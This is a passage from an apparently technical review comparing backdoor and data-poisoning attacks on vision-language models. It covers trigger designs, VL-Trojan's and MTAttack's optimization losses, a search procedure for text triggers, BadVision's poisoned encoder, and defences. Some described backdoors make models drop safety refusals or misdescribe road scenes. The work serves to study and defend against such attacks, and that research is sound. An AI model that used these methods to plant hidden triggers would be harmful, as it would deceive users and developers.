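| Blended, LLaVA, 5% | 99.4% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 77.8% | 98.1% |
| SIG, LLaVA, 5% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 66.1% | 68.3% | 92.3% |

Here Blended does far better than the patch at 1%, unlike in *VL-Trojan*. SIG fails at 1%. For dropped refusals on LLaVA, the model complied with 31.0% of harmful requests that had SIG's stripes and 28.2% of those that didn't, so the stripes made little difference. At 5%, SIG catches up on most targets, but its success rate for dropped refusals is still only 66.1%, with false activations at 16.3%. The paper's summary that every image trigger reaches a consistently high success rate at 5% therefore slightly overstates the results.

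Blended's success rate drops by a third or more on Qwen2.5-VL for three of the five targets, and by more than a fifth for the other two. The two models have different encoders, connectors and language models, and the benchmark has no experiment that isolates the effect of any of these components.

It also includes ImgTrojan, an attack written for vision-language models, which replaces the whole picture with a fixed one. This makes the encoder's output identical for every triggered input, so the model has only one list of vectors to recognize. At a 1% poisoning rate, the attack produced the fixed refusal on 99.9% of triggered inputs with LLaVA and 94.9% with Qwen2.5-VL.

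*Revisiting Backdoor Attacks* gave the attacker the highest poisoning rate, 10%, on the same family of captioning data that *VL-Trojan* used. All six visual attacks tested succeeded more than 76.10% of the time: the patch, Blended, WaNet, LowFrequency, InputAware and DualKey, which optimizes its patch. Blended reached 97.62% on COCO and 99.50% on Flickr-30K.

WaNet and InputAware did worse than the others at lower rates. The paper attributes this to their dependence on adjustments during training, which an attacker who controls only the data can't make. That explanation is sensible but untested, because no run gave the attacker control of training.

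The paper's later results allow a rough estimate of the attack success rates on unchanged images at 5% poisoning. They include each attack's success rate on changed image styles and the ratio of that rate to the one on unchanged images. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 99% or more for the patch on COCO, 70% for LowFrequency and 54% for InputAware. The patch's result is close to the 99.0% that *BackdoorVLM* measured for fixed refusals at 5%, and both attacks used around 1,000 altered examples. On this evidence, the papers disagree about the patch mainly because they tested it with different amounts of poisoned data.

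*Revisiting Backdoor Attacks* also describes a test with a larger and noisier tuning set of 350,000 examples, in which 0.2% means 700 altered examples. The supplement reports these success rates on COCO:

| Trigger | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 99.48% | 99.94% | 99.96% |
| Patch | 81.32% | 97.48% | 99.86% |
| LowFrequency | 76.52% | 93.52% | 96.35% |

At a 0.5% poisoning rate, a patch trigger succeeded 37.3% of the time in *VL-Trojan*, where that rate meant 116 examples, and 97.48% of the time here, where it meant 1,750. Even a frequency trigger works with enough poisoned examples.

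In one experiment in the paper's supplement, however, no attack succeeded more than 3.20% of the time. The target was a LLaVA model with about 3 million trainable parameters, compared with more than a billion in OpenFlamingo. Blended, the best of the attacks, had reached 97.3% on the LLaVA model in *BackdoorVLM*, whose language model was also trained. The paper recommends limiting the number of tunable parameters as a defence. But the LLaVA models in this experiment had CIDEr scores of only about 50 on captions, so they may have learned little of anything from the tuning. Before relying on this defence, a developer would want to know how much it hurts the model's performance.

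### Why a faint overlay can beat a patch

*BackdoorVLM* suggests that Blended and ImgTrojan work at 1% because they alter a large area of the image, and that SIG fails at 1% because the models are robust to frequency-domain triggers. Both explanations are conjectures. No experiment in the benchmark varies the area of one trigger while holding the rest constant, and the claim about robustness is hard to reconcile with the 98.8% that SIG reached on fixed refusals at 5%.

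The paper's one piece of direct evidence comes from Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most influence a model's output. On two example pictures, the heatmap for the patch was concentrated on the patch, while the heatmap for Blended was spread out. The paper infers that a model may need to detect only part of the overlay, which might explain Blended's higher success rate, but two pictures are too few to establish this.

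Within a single kind of trigger, size affects how often the attack succeeds. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) varied the width of the square patch in TrojVLM, an attack with a custom loss. Patches 5 and 10 pixels wide succeeded less often than larger ones, and a 20-pixel patch was effective even though it covered under 0.8% of the image. The attacker in TrojVLM controls the training, so the sizes that worked may not work for an attacker who can only alter data.

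In the simplified model from the previous section, learning speed grows with the square of the distance the trigger moves the embedding. This suggests how covering a larger area could help. If the readout had separate weights for each of the 576 squares that LLaVA's encoder processes, the squared distances would add up across squares. The 30-pixel patch in *BackdoorVLM* touches at most 16 squares, while an overlay touches all of them, at least 36 times as many. The overlay would therefore match the patch even if it moved each square's vector only a sixth as far. The patch also lands in a different place each time, which makes its average effect on any one square smaller still and would give the overlay a further advantage.

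This is only an illustration. Real language models share weights across positions, and the squares exchange information inside the encoder, so a patch can affect vectors far from its own position.

The area a trigger covers can't fully explain its success, because SIG also covers the whole image. *BackdoorVLM* used SIG stripes with an intensity of 40, which typically change each pixel by about 28 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. Blended changes pixels by at most 51 levels, and by much less where the cartoon and the photo have similar brightness. The two triggers are thus about equally strong and equally widespread, yet at a 1% poisoning rate Blended made LLaVA give the fixed refusal 97.3% of the time, while SIG never did.

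The encoder may respond differently to each trigger. A caption might mention a cartoon character, so CLIP's training encourages representing one, even when it is faint. Smooth stripes look more like shadows or uneven lighting, which captions usually leave out. Recognizable content can't be a requirement, however, because the Blended trigger in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks* was random noise, and it worked very well. Sharp edges and fine texture may be enough to shift the embedding. Measuring how far each trigger shifts the encoder's output would help settle this, but neither paper reports those distances.

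The same reasoning would explain why the subtlest triggers fail. ISSBA and FTrojan are meant to leave a picture looking the same, and an encoder trained to capture what a picture shows will tend to give the altered picture the same vectors. ISSBA's pixel changes also vary from image to image, so any shifts they cause in the vectors may not point in a common direction. Shrinking a picture to the encoder's input size could weaken both triggers, since it averages neighbouring pixels and removes fine detail.

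None of this explains the result in *VL-Trojan*, where the patch beat Blended on captions. The compression in OpenFlamingo's perceiver resampler may remove some of the benefit of spreading a trigger over the whole picture. The ranking of triggers also depends on how each paper built them. The safest reading is that Blended needs the fewest altered examples in two of the three studies, and that most designs work with a few thousand examples.

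### When the target is a sentence

A backdoor in an image classifier only has to make one label more likely than the others. Researchers who adapt these attacks to vision-language models usually keep the same poisoning method but replace the target label with a sentence. In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, for example, the poisoned examples for BadNets, Blended, ISSBA and WaNet contain the attack target instead of the original response.

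The model now chooses each token separately, but for a fixed sentence, nearly all of the difficulty is in producing the first token. Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens and the trigger raises the probability of the first one to 60%. Each later token then follows from the text before it, with a probability of perhaps 99.9%. The whole sentence has a probability of $0.6 \times 0.999^{19} \approx 0.59$, only slightly lower than that of the first token alone.

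A system that always picks the likeliest token would write the full refusal every time in this example, but would never write it if a normal opening were slightly likelier. This could be why the success rate can jump from 0% to 99% with more altered examples. The target may also need less than half of the probability to be picked, because normal answers can start in many ways, such as "The", "A" or "In", which split the rest. A confident classifier, by contrast, puts most of its probability on one correct label.

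Other targets put the decisive choice elsewhere:

- With appended text, the trigger has to make the attacker's sentence likelier than the marker that ends the response, many tokens after the model began writing. Blended on Qwen2.5-VL at 1% managed this 29.9% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the fixed refusal.
- With a swapped concept, the choice comes in the middle of a sentence, wherever the word "car" would go, and the model has to respond to the trigger and the car together. Blended reached only 77.8% on LLaVA even at 5%. A trigger word in the instruction did no better at 1%, so much of the difficulty lies in the target and not in the image trigger.
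- With an answer about another image, there is no fixed wording to memorize. The model has to answer many different questions as if it were looking at the Mona Lisa. SIG managed 92.3% at 5%, well ahead of the patch.

The choice of words can also matter. When Liang and colleagues replaced "banana" with other objects, such as a turtle or a telephone, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the success rate changed. The supplement to *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks* compared "banana" with "chair", "drugs", "bomb" and "weapon", and all five had success rates between 96.29% and 96.83% on COCO. These results are compatible because differences between words disappear when an attack is close to its maximum success rate, but may decide whether it works when there are 23 altered examples.

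SIG is harder to hide when the model produces free text. Against image classifiers, it could keep every label correct because the altered pictures really belonged to the target class. In these tests the response changes too, so a striped street scene comes with a caption about a banana, and anyone who compares the two can see that something is wrong. The same is true of ISSBA, FTrojan and WaNet, even though they are designed to keep the picture looking normal.

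## Image triggers optimized against the vision encoder

Most of the borrowed triggers were designed without measuring how a vision encoder would respond to them. An attacker who has a copy of the victim's encoder can search for a pattern that it already maps far from clean images, then put that pattern into the training examples. A frozen encoder suits this attack because the developer tunes the model with the same encoder the attacker measured.

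VL-Trojan optimizes its image trigger against the vision encoder, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the connector or the language model. Liang and colleagues call the search for the trigger an "isolating and clustering strategy", with one loss term for isolating and one for clustering.

### The two terms in VL-Trojan's loss

Liang and colleagues train a small generator network that turns random numbers into a patch. At each step they paste the patch onto some pictures, run them through the encoder, and adjust the generator to lower the loss. They use only the pictures they plan to alter, which reduces the computation needed.

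Let $e_i$ be the embedding of clean picture $i$, and $e'_i$ the embedding of the same picture with the patch. Let $c_i$ be the embedding of the picture's caption, which the attacker can compute because CLIP places pictures and captions in a shared space. The loss compares embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For a batch of $N$ pictures, the first term is

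$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\cos(e'_i, e_i) + \cos(e'_i, c_i)\big]$$

Lowering $\mathcal{L}_1$ pushes each triggered picture away from its clean version and its caption. The connector then receives different inputs for the clean and triggered versions, which removes the training conflict. The caption term penalizes a triggered picture that CLIP would still match to its original caption.

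The second term is

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\cos(e'_i, e'_{i+1})$$

This loss term pulls triggered pictures towards each other, comparing neighbours in a shuffled batch instead of every possible pair. With the triggered pictures in one cluster, the model has to learn only one association from a few dozen examples, rather than the many it would need if the patch moved each picture in a different direction. The full loss is a weighted sum, $\alpha\mathcal{L}_1 + \beta\mathcal{L}_2$.

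In the simplified model from the section on frozen encoders, every embedding moved by the same vector, of length $d$, and learning speed grew with $d^2$. If each picture's embedding instead moves by its own vector, learning speed grows with the squared length of the average move. For many moves of equal length $d$, that is $d^2$ times the average cosine similarity between two pictures' moves. With an average similarity of 0.25, the model learns a quarter as fast as it would if all the moves were identical.

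The first term makes the moves long. The second makes them point in similar directions, but only if the triggered images cluster outside the clean ones. If they clustered in the middle of the clean images, the moves would point in all directions and average out to almost zero.

Neither term includes the target output. The patch makes the encoder's representation of a street scene unlike any in the clean data, rather than similar to that of a banana. The altered triplets then teach the model to answer such inputs with the banana sentence.

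### What each term contributes

Liang and colleagues tested the terms separately on the 3-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo, with 58 triplets (0.25%) poisoned. The table gives attack success rates on two sets of photographs and the CIDEr score on clean COCO pictures.

| Image trigger | COCO | Flickr-30K | Clean CIDEr, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 0.66% | 0.10% | 88.95 |
| First term only | 88.96% | 89.30% | 88.02 |
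| Second term only | 16.64% | 21.10% | 88.22 |
| Both terms | 96.68% | 98.30% | 89.74 |

The first term accounts for most of the attack's success. Adding the second cuts the failure rate on COCO from 11.0% to 3.3%. The second term alone leaves the triggered images overlapping heavily with the clean ones, as Liang and colleagues point out, and the attack fails more than three-quarters of the time. The simplified model predicts this order, although the figures have no error bars and a second run might shift them by a few points.

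With 116 altered triplets, the optimized image trigger alone had a 99.94% success rate on COCO. With 23, a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the full attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the borrowed triggers had success rates close to zero. Training made three passes through the data, so those 23 triplets gave the model 69 exposures to altered examples.

VL-Trojan also did far better in the cross-task test, where it reached 99.98% on COCO and no borrowed trigger had passed 40%.

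VL-Trojan's success rate also stayed high on all three sizes of OpenFlamingo, which share an encoder and so separate clean and triggered pictures equally well. It remained high even when the prompt contained clean worked examples, which had weakened the borrowed triggers. Liang and colleagues explain that a model can retain the backdoor association when the triggered embeddings are distinctive. A simpler explanation is that an attack with a success rate near 100% can weaken considerably before the rate visibly drops.

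The main weakness is that the image trigger often fails when the attacker has to optimize it against a different version of CLIP from the one the victim model uses. Liang and colleagues add a text trigger to compensate. *BackdoorVLM* reran VL-Trojan only with the combined trigger, so its near-perfect results don't show how well the image trigger works alone.

The isolated cluster could also make the attack detectable. Liang and colleagues suggest screening a dataset for images whose encoder embeddings are close to one another but far from nearly all others. They also suggest slightly distorting the training images so that the patch no longer produces the embedding it was optimized for. They report no test results for either defence.

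### Several triggers, each with its own answer

*MTAttack* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) planted up to four image triggers in a single round of instruction tuning, each with a different target output. In the main experiments, each trigger made the model caption any picture as a scene with a particular public figure. Like VL-Trojan, the attack requires the encoder's weights and the ability to add altered examples to the tuning data.

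Running a method like VL-Trojan four times and pooling the altered examples can produce triggers that conflict with each other. VL-Trojan's loss pushes triggered pictures away from clean ones, but not one trigger's pictures away from another's. Two searches can therefore end up in the same region, and the model then has to give two different answers to nearly the same vectors. The frozen encoder caused the same conflict for the plain patch, but here it arises between two triggers.

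Wang and colleagues measure this with a target confusion rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce one of the attacker's answers but the wrong one. Suppose a model always notices that some trigger is present but can't tell which. On average it will be right half the time with two triggers and a quarter of the time with four. SIG's stripes on LLaVA-1.5 came close to this pattern on Flickr-30K:

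- With one trigger, the attack succeeded 93.00% of the time.
- With two, it succeeded 51.10% of the time and gave the other trigger's answer 45.40% of the time.
- With four, success fell to 27.93% and confusion rose to 69.43%.

MTAttack avoids this by optimizing all the triggers together. Each trigger is a faint change spread over the whole picture, with a cap on how much any pixel can change. Each also gets a prototype, a vector that the search adjusts along with the triggers and that serves as the centre of the trigger's own region. Let $e^{(i)}$ be the embedding of a picture with trigger $i$, let $p_1, \dots, p_N$ be the prototypes of the $N$ triggers, and let $p_0$ be a prototype for clean pictures. The first of two loss terms is

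$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSP}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(e^{(i)}, p_i)\big)}{\sum_{k=0}^{N}\exp\big(\cos(e^{(i)}, p_k)\big)}\right]$$

where the average runs over clean pictures that the attacker sets aside for the search. This is the loss of a classifier with $N+1$ categories. It falls when a picture with trigger 2 lies close to prototype 2 and far from all the others. The second term tightens each cluster by penalizing the squared distance to its own prototype:

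$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert e^{(i)} - p_i\big\rVert^2\right]$$

Neither formula contains the embedding of a clean picture, so neither ties $p_0$ to where clean pictures lie in the embedding space. The code may include a step that the formulas omit, or the embeddings of triggered pictures may end up far enough from the clean ones anyway.

Wang and colleagues call each cluster a "proxy class", a new category of picture that the altered examples connect to a target output. They contrast this with earlier attacks, including VL-Trojan, which they describe as pulling triggered pictures towards the target. That description doesn't fit the losses in the 2024 version of VL-Trojan, which don't include the target, so the two methods are more alike than the contrast suggests. The difference is that MTAttack separates the triggers from one another.

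The next table gives the results with four triggers. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the target confusion rate. MiniGPT-v2 is another open vision-language model, and all three models have 7 billion parameters.

| Model and test pictures | Blended | VL-Trojan | MTAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2, Flickr-30K | 71.95% / 27.28% | 75.83% / 22.50% | 99.03% / 0.20% |
| MiniGPT-v2, COCO | 73.53% / 24.88% | 97.73% / 1.83% | 99.20% / 0.03% |
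| LLaVA-1.5, Flickr-30K | 92.35% / 7.43% | 92.18% / 7.73% | 98.13% / 1.85% |
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO | 93.70% / 6.13% | 92.38% / 7.43% | 99.43% / 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Flickr-30K | 45.45% / 46.05% | 40.75% / 46.20% | 95.55% / 4.25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, COCO | 38.35% / 45.43% | 0.05% / 70.08% | 98.53% / 0.90% |

MTAttack has the highest success rate and the lowest confusion in every row. On LLaVA its lead is modest, and Blended, which uses no optimization, does about as well as VL-Trojan. With a single trigger, VL-Trojan and MTAttack both reach 99.90% success on LLaVA with Flickr-30K, so MTAttack's advantage comes from handling several triggers at once.

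The Qwen2.5-VL rows are less trustworthy as a measure of VL-Trojan. With one trigger, it succeeded 99.50% of the time on COCO but only 4.00% on Flickr-30K. In the last row, which has four triggers, 70% of replies contained an attacker's answer, but the success rate was 0.05%. If the model couldn't tell the triggers apart, about a quarter of those replies would have been right by chance, for a success rate of about 17.5%. The much lower rate means that the model's answers did depend on the trigger, but in the wrong way. A mismatch between triggers and targets somewhere in the experiment would produce this result more easily than overlapping embeddings would.

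Each of MTAttack's two terms works well alone. On LLaVA with four triggers and COCO pictures, the first term alone gave 98.78% success and 1.23% confusion, the second alone gave 98.48% and 1.50%, and the two together gave 99.43% and 0.58%. The second term's result is surprising, since that term would be satisfied if all four clusters sat in the same place. The prototypes may start far enough apart that the clusters never meet. Because each term works alone, the ablation doesn't explain the gap between MTAttack and VL-Trojan. Some of the gap could come from the shape of the trigger, since VL-Trojan uses a patch and MTAttack changes the whole picture.

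A trigger that carries no information about its target should be reusable with other targets, and Wang and colleagues confirmed this. They kept the triggers from the public-figure experiment and tuned Qwen2.5-VL with three new targets: descriptions of road signs, harmful behaviour and website links. With four triggers, the success rates on Flickr-30K were 96.80%, 94.60% and 96.08%, respectively.

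They also tested the kind of screening that Liang and colleagues had proposed, using a published detector for poisoned training examples. The detector scored 0.79 on VL-Trojan's examples and 0.69 on MTAttack's, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing the most suspicious 20% of the training data cut VL-Trojan's success rate on LLaVA from 92.18% to 63.70%, but cut MTAttack's only from 98.13% to 96.80%.

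Blurring, cropping or compressing the images also did little against MTAttack, whose success rate on LLaVA stayed above 95%. Cropping reduced VL-Trojan's to 32.70%. But Wang and colleagues tested MTAttack on the same distortions they had used when optimizing its triggers. Further tuning of the backdoored Qwen2.5-VL on clean examples, up to twice as many as the poisoned ones, left MTAttack's success rate above 80%.

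### Changing the encoder instead of the trigger

In BadVision, the attacker alters the vision encoder and publishes it for others to build on, whereas VL-Trojan and MTAttack leave the encoder unchanged. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, assume that the attacker has the weights of a clean encoder and a set of pictures, which can be unrelated to anything the encoder or its users have seen. They used 5,000 pictures from PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs. The attacker needs no captions and doesn't have to know which language model, connector or tuning data a developer will later add.

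Freezing the encoder, which hindered the plain patch, helps this attacker because a developer who downloads the altered encoder and freezes it keeps the backdoor unchanged.

The aim is to make the encoder treat any triggered picture as one particular target picture. In the first of two stages, Liu and Zhang leave the encoder alone and search for a faint pattern, with a cap of 8 brightness levels out of 255, that moves every picture's embedding towards the target's. In the second, they fix that pattern and adjust the encoder. If $f_0$ is the clean encoder, $f$ the altered one, $\Delta$ the trigger and $x^*$ the target picture, the two main terms are

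$$\mathcal{L}_e = -\mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos\big(f(x+\Delta),\, f_0(x^*)\big)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_u = -\mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos\big(f(x),\, f_0(x)\big)\big]$$

Lowering $\mathcal{L}_e$ moves the embeddings of triggered images toward the target, while lowering $\mathcal{L}_u$ keeps the embeddings of clean images close to their original values. The weights have to change less if the trigger already shifts embeddings toward the target before training starts.

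A third term protects the attack from the detector DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that makes an encoder give nearly the same output for every picture. During training, Liu and Zhang keep generating such patterns and train the encoder to respond to them as the clean encoder would. DECREE flags an encoder when the relative size of the pattern it finds is less than 0.1. The clean CLIP encoder scored 0.223, BadVision's encoder scored 0.220, and the version trained without the third term scored 0.051.

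Their comparison with a clean encoder helps explain the design of VL-Trojan and MTAttack. On COCO images, the average similarity to the target image was 0.286 without a trigger. A faint pattern optimized against the clean CLIP encoder raised it to 0.548, and LLaVA-1.5 then described the target for 21% of the images. With the altered encoder, the similarity was 0.850 and the success rate was 100%. It is evidently difficult to move every image's embedding to one chosen point with a faint pattern when the encoder can't change. VL-Trojan and MTAttack only have to move the embeddings somewhere unusual, because the altered training examples teach the model how to respond to them.

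Across five sets of pictures, BadVision succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which use different encoders. An attack counted as a success if the caption included the main subject of the target picture. LLaVA's CIDEr score on COCO was 91.2 with the clean encoder, 86.6 with the altered one, and 1.6 when the trigger was present.

The altered encoder misrepresents the image to the model, which then answers follow-up questions in its own words based on that false image. In one example, LLaVA told a driver facing a red light that the road was clear. The altered encoder also worked immediately in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, which uses the same encoder, with a 100% success rate and no false activations. By contrast, an attacker who poisons instruction-tuning data has to get the altered examples into each new model's training.

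Tuning the encoder on clean data didn't remove the backdoor. After three passes through 30,000 clean Flickr pictures, the attack still succeeded about 94% of the time. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that websites often resize or compress pictures, which may destroy a faint trigger.

### BadVision in the benchmark

*BackdoorVLM* reran BadVision with the Mona Lisa as the target picture. The attack succeeded on 52.7% of triggered inputs, compared with 85.6% for ordinary tuning of the encoder. It left the model's normal behaviour almost unchanged, with no false activations and scores close to the untuned model's on captions (105.4 against 106.1) and question answering (76.5 against 76.7).

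Part of the gap may come from the trigger. The caption of the benchmark's results table lists the plain patch as the trigger for every method, but the appendix describes a run with BadVision's official code, which optimizes its own trigger. If the run used the patch, it skipped the attack's first stage. When Liu and Zhang removed that stage, the similarity to the target fell from 0.851 to 0.658, which could easily account for a halved success rate.

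The scoring may account for more of it. The benchmark uses varied questions and counts an attack as successful only if the reply names the target picture's main subject. The other methods train the model on replies that do this, often by pointing out that the question doesn't match the picture, but BadVision doesn't. If its trigger makes the model see the Mona Lisa and the question is how many people are in the photo, the model might truthfully answer "one". That answer would show that the backdoor worked but count as a failure. Liu and Zhang measured success only on captions, which almost always name the main subject.

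The two encoder attacks in the benchmark also require different access. Ordinary tuning of the encoder computes its loss on the language model's replies, so the attacker needs the complete model. BadVision obtained its 52.7% without using the language model.

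## Text triggers, combined triggers and which one the model learns

An attacker who can alter training examples can change the instruction as easily as the picture, and in most published tests a text trigger works better than a small patch. Text doesn't pass through the vision encoder, so freezing the encoder does nothing to stop a text trigger. The embedding table also gives the language model the same vector for a token every time, whatever the picture. In the simplified model from the section on frozen encoders, learning speed grew with the square of the distance the trigger moved the input, and a strange word in a short question probably moves it far.

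### What makes a phrase a good trigger

Most text triggers come from earlier attacks on language models. The common designs are:

- A rare word. The attacker puts a made-up or very uncommon word, or several of them, somewhere in the instruction.
- A whole sentence. AddSent adds an ordinary sentence that has nothing to do with the question.
- Odd characters. The trigger is a string of symbols that nobody would normally type. GCG, a search method that uses a model's gradients, tends to produce such strings.
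- A changed style. StyleBkd rewrites the instruction in a particular manner, such as that of the Bible, without a fixed word or phrase.

*Revisiting Backdoor Attacks* compared these designs in the OpenFlamingo test it also used for image triggers. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a six-character trigger of ordinary characters succeeded 4.78% of the time on COCO. A twelve-character one succeeded 54.38% of the time, and AddSent, also twelve characters long, 51.28%. A six-character GCG string with special symbols succeeded more than 99% of the time. StyleBkd, which changed 6.7 characters on average, still did poorly at high poisoning rates.

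The paper attributes GCG's success to the rarity of special symbols in the training data. That is plausible, but GCG also optimizes its string against a model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of rare symbols from the effect of optimization. The paper also ranks character-level triggers above sentences, based on only a three-point gap.

A text trigger should work better if it is rare in clean instructions. Suppose 116 of a dataset's 23,200 triplets are altered, and the trigger is a common word that also appears in 5% of the clean instructions. About 1,150 clean triplets then contain the word and have normal responses, so only about 9% of the examples containing it have the target output. A model that relied on the word alone would usually still find a normal answer more likely. If the trigger is a string that never appears in clean instructions, every example containing it has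 the target output. The string can be made of common words, because an everyday sentence about something else is also absent from clean questions.

Style triggers have no fixed string for the model to learn. Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, tested a Bible-style trigger on four models with 250 altered examples and 5,000 clean ones. It succeeded between 60% and 86% of the time, while a single inserted word succeeded every time. They suggest that restyling questions about pictures changes little because these questions are usually neutral in tone.

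### VL-Trojan's search for a phrase

The combined trigger in VL-Trojan pairs its optimized patch with a short string, which Liang and colleagues also choose by optimization. Let $x_i$ be a clean instruction, $x_i \oplus s$ the same instruction with the string $s$ added, and $h$ a text encoder. The search looks for the string that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(h(x_i \oplus s),\, h(x_i)\big)$$

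This is the text counterpart of the first term in the image loss, because it pushes the prompt's embedding away from its original position. There is no clustering term, and one probably isn't needed because every altered prompt contains the same characters.

Gradient descent can adjust pixels a little at a time, but it can't change a letter by a small amount. The search therefore builds the string one character at a time:

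1. Start with an empty string and try every allowed character.
2. Add each candidate to the clean instructions and measure the loss.
3. Keep the few candidates with the lowest loss.
4. Extend each of those by every allowed character, and repeat until the string reaches its maximum length.
5. Return the string with the lowest loss found at any step.

With 100 allowed characters, a length of three and five candidates kept at each step, the search tests $100 + 500 + 500 = 1{,}100$ strings, compared with a million for an exhaustive search. The length limit keeps the string inconspicuous in a short question.

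The search needs only a text encoder's outputs, and an attacker who knows nothing about the victim model can use any available encoder.

### When the attacker has the wrong encoder

Liang and colleagues also tested VL-Trojan with triggers built on three versions of CLIP other than ViT-L/14, the one used by the victim model, OpenFlamingo. They altered 116 triplets, as before. The table gives attack success rates.

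| Encoder used to build the trigger | Image trigger alone | Image and text triggers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 (the victim's own) | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.10% | 97.72% |
| ViT-H/14 | 0.68% | 99.64% |
| RN50 | 64.62% | 99.78% |

A patch made with an encoder other than the victim's usually fails. The patch from ViT-H/14 did no better than a plain patch with half as many altered examples, and a plot of the victim's embeddings shows triggered and clean pictures overlapping again. The exception is the patch from RN50, which transferred best even though RN50 is the only convolutional encoder of the four and the least like the victim's. The paper doesn't explain why.

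Adding the text trigger brought every success rate to at least 97.72%. Liang and colleagues conclude that the text trigger depends less on access to the victim. The results support that, but no run used the text trigger alone, so the experiment can't show whether the patch still contributed anything. For ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14, the simplest explanation is that the text trigger caused nearly all the successful attacks. All four encoders are also versions of CLIP, which makes the test less demanding.

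### Text triggers and combined triggers at 1%

*BackdoorVLM* planted text triggers in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with about 200 altered examples each. The plain patch mostly failed at this poisoning rate. The table gives attack success rates.

| Trigger and model | Fixed refusal | Appended text | Dropped safety refusal | Swapped concept | Answer about another image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
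| One rare word, LLaVA | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 73.0% | 98.4% |
| One rare word, Qwen | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.5% | 99.0% |
| Added sentence, LLaVA | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 53.1% | 99.7% |
| Added sentence, Qwen | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 18.2% | 99.6% |

False activations were at most 1.1%, except for the added sentence on Qwen's swapped concept, where they reached 8.1%.

Results on four of the five targets are close to the maximum. On the fifth, the swapped concept, which was also hard for image triggers, longer triggers did worse. On LLaVA, one rare word reached 73.0%, four rare words 61.2% and the sentence 53.1%, and the order was the same on Qwen. So the advantage of longer triggers in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks* doesn't hold for every target. Length may matter mainly when a short trigger is too weak for the model to learn at all.

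Combined triggers did about as well. VL-Trojan's trigger, a trigger based on MABA, and a rare word paired with a random patch all succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first three targets with both models. MABA, the attack that *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks* proposes, puts symbols around words in the instruction and a visible shape over an important part of the picture. *BackdoorVLM* uses its own simplified version of MABA.

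The dual-key backdoor of 2022 was meant to need both parts, so the benchmark also tested each half of the combined triggers separately. The text half almost always worked alone. When LLaVA was trained on a rare word combined with a patch, the word alone produced the fixed refusal 100.0% of the time and the patch alone never did. Even VL-Trojan's optimized patch, which had worked alone on OpenFlamingo, produced none of the first three targets on LLaVA without the text.

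The image half contributed most on targets that depend on the picture:

- For LLaVA's swapped concept, MABA's text half succeeded 47.7% of the time and the full trigger 62.5%.
- The benchmark's version of the dual-key attack uses an ordinary English word as its text half. On the same target the word alone reached 22.6%, the patch alone 9.7% and both together 36.4%.

Longer training didn't teach the model to respond to the image trigger alone. The combined trigger, a rare word plus an image patch, reached nearly 100% attack success on most targets after one pass through the data. Over five passes, the word alone stayed just as effective and the patch alone stayed near zero. *BackdoorVLM* suggests that a model stops learning the image trigger once it has learned the text trigger.

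### Why the stronger half crowds out the weaker one

The simplified model makes that explanation more precise. Give the linear readout two sets of weights, one for text and one for the image, and suppose the text trigger moves its input by a distance $d_t$ and the image trigger by $d_i$. Each altered example pushes both sets of weights by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the current probability of the target output. The shifts in the score that the two halves produce therefore stay in a fixed ratio:

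$$\frac{\text{shift from the image}}{\text{shift from the text}} = \frac{d_i^2}{d_t^2}$$

Once $p$ is near 1, the push disappears for both halves, however little the model has learned about the image.

Raising the target's probability from 0.01% to 99% takes a total shift of about 13.8 in its log-odds. With $d_t = 1$ and $d_i = 0.2$, the text trigger supplies 13.3 of this and the image trigger 0.5. The text trigger alone gives the target a probability of 98%, while the image trigger alone raises it from 0.010% to only 0.017%.

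The same image trigger would eventually work if used alone, because the push would continue until the image had supplied the whole shift. This illustration leaves out how the language model combines its inputs, but it reproduces the pattern in the benchmark, including the fact that extra passes did not help.

### Teaching the model to require both halves

*BackdoorVLM* then tried to force the model to use the image. For every altered example with the full trigger, it added two negative examples with the normal response, one with only the text half of the trigger and one with only the image half. This triples the number of examples the attacker has to insert, from about 200 to about 600, although 400 of them have correct answers.

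In the table, each cell gives the success rate with the text half alone, then with both halves.

| Trigger, model and negatives | Fixed refusal | Appended text | Dropped safety refusal | Swapped concept | Answer about another image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and plain patch, LLaVA, without | 100.0% / 100.0% | 99.3% / 99.2% | 99.9% / 99.9% | 74.2% / 77.5% | 98.7% / 98.7% |
| Word and plain patch, LLaVA, with | 79.1% / 81.7% | 42.6% / 45.6% | 19.7% / 24.0% | 23.2% / 26.8% | 45.9% / 49.6% |
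| VL-Trojan, LLaVA, without | 100.0% / 100.0% | 100.0% / 99.9% | 99.9% / 99.9% | 66.2% / 68.3% | 96.8% / 98.6% |
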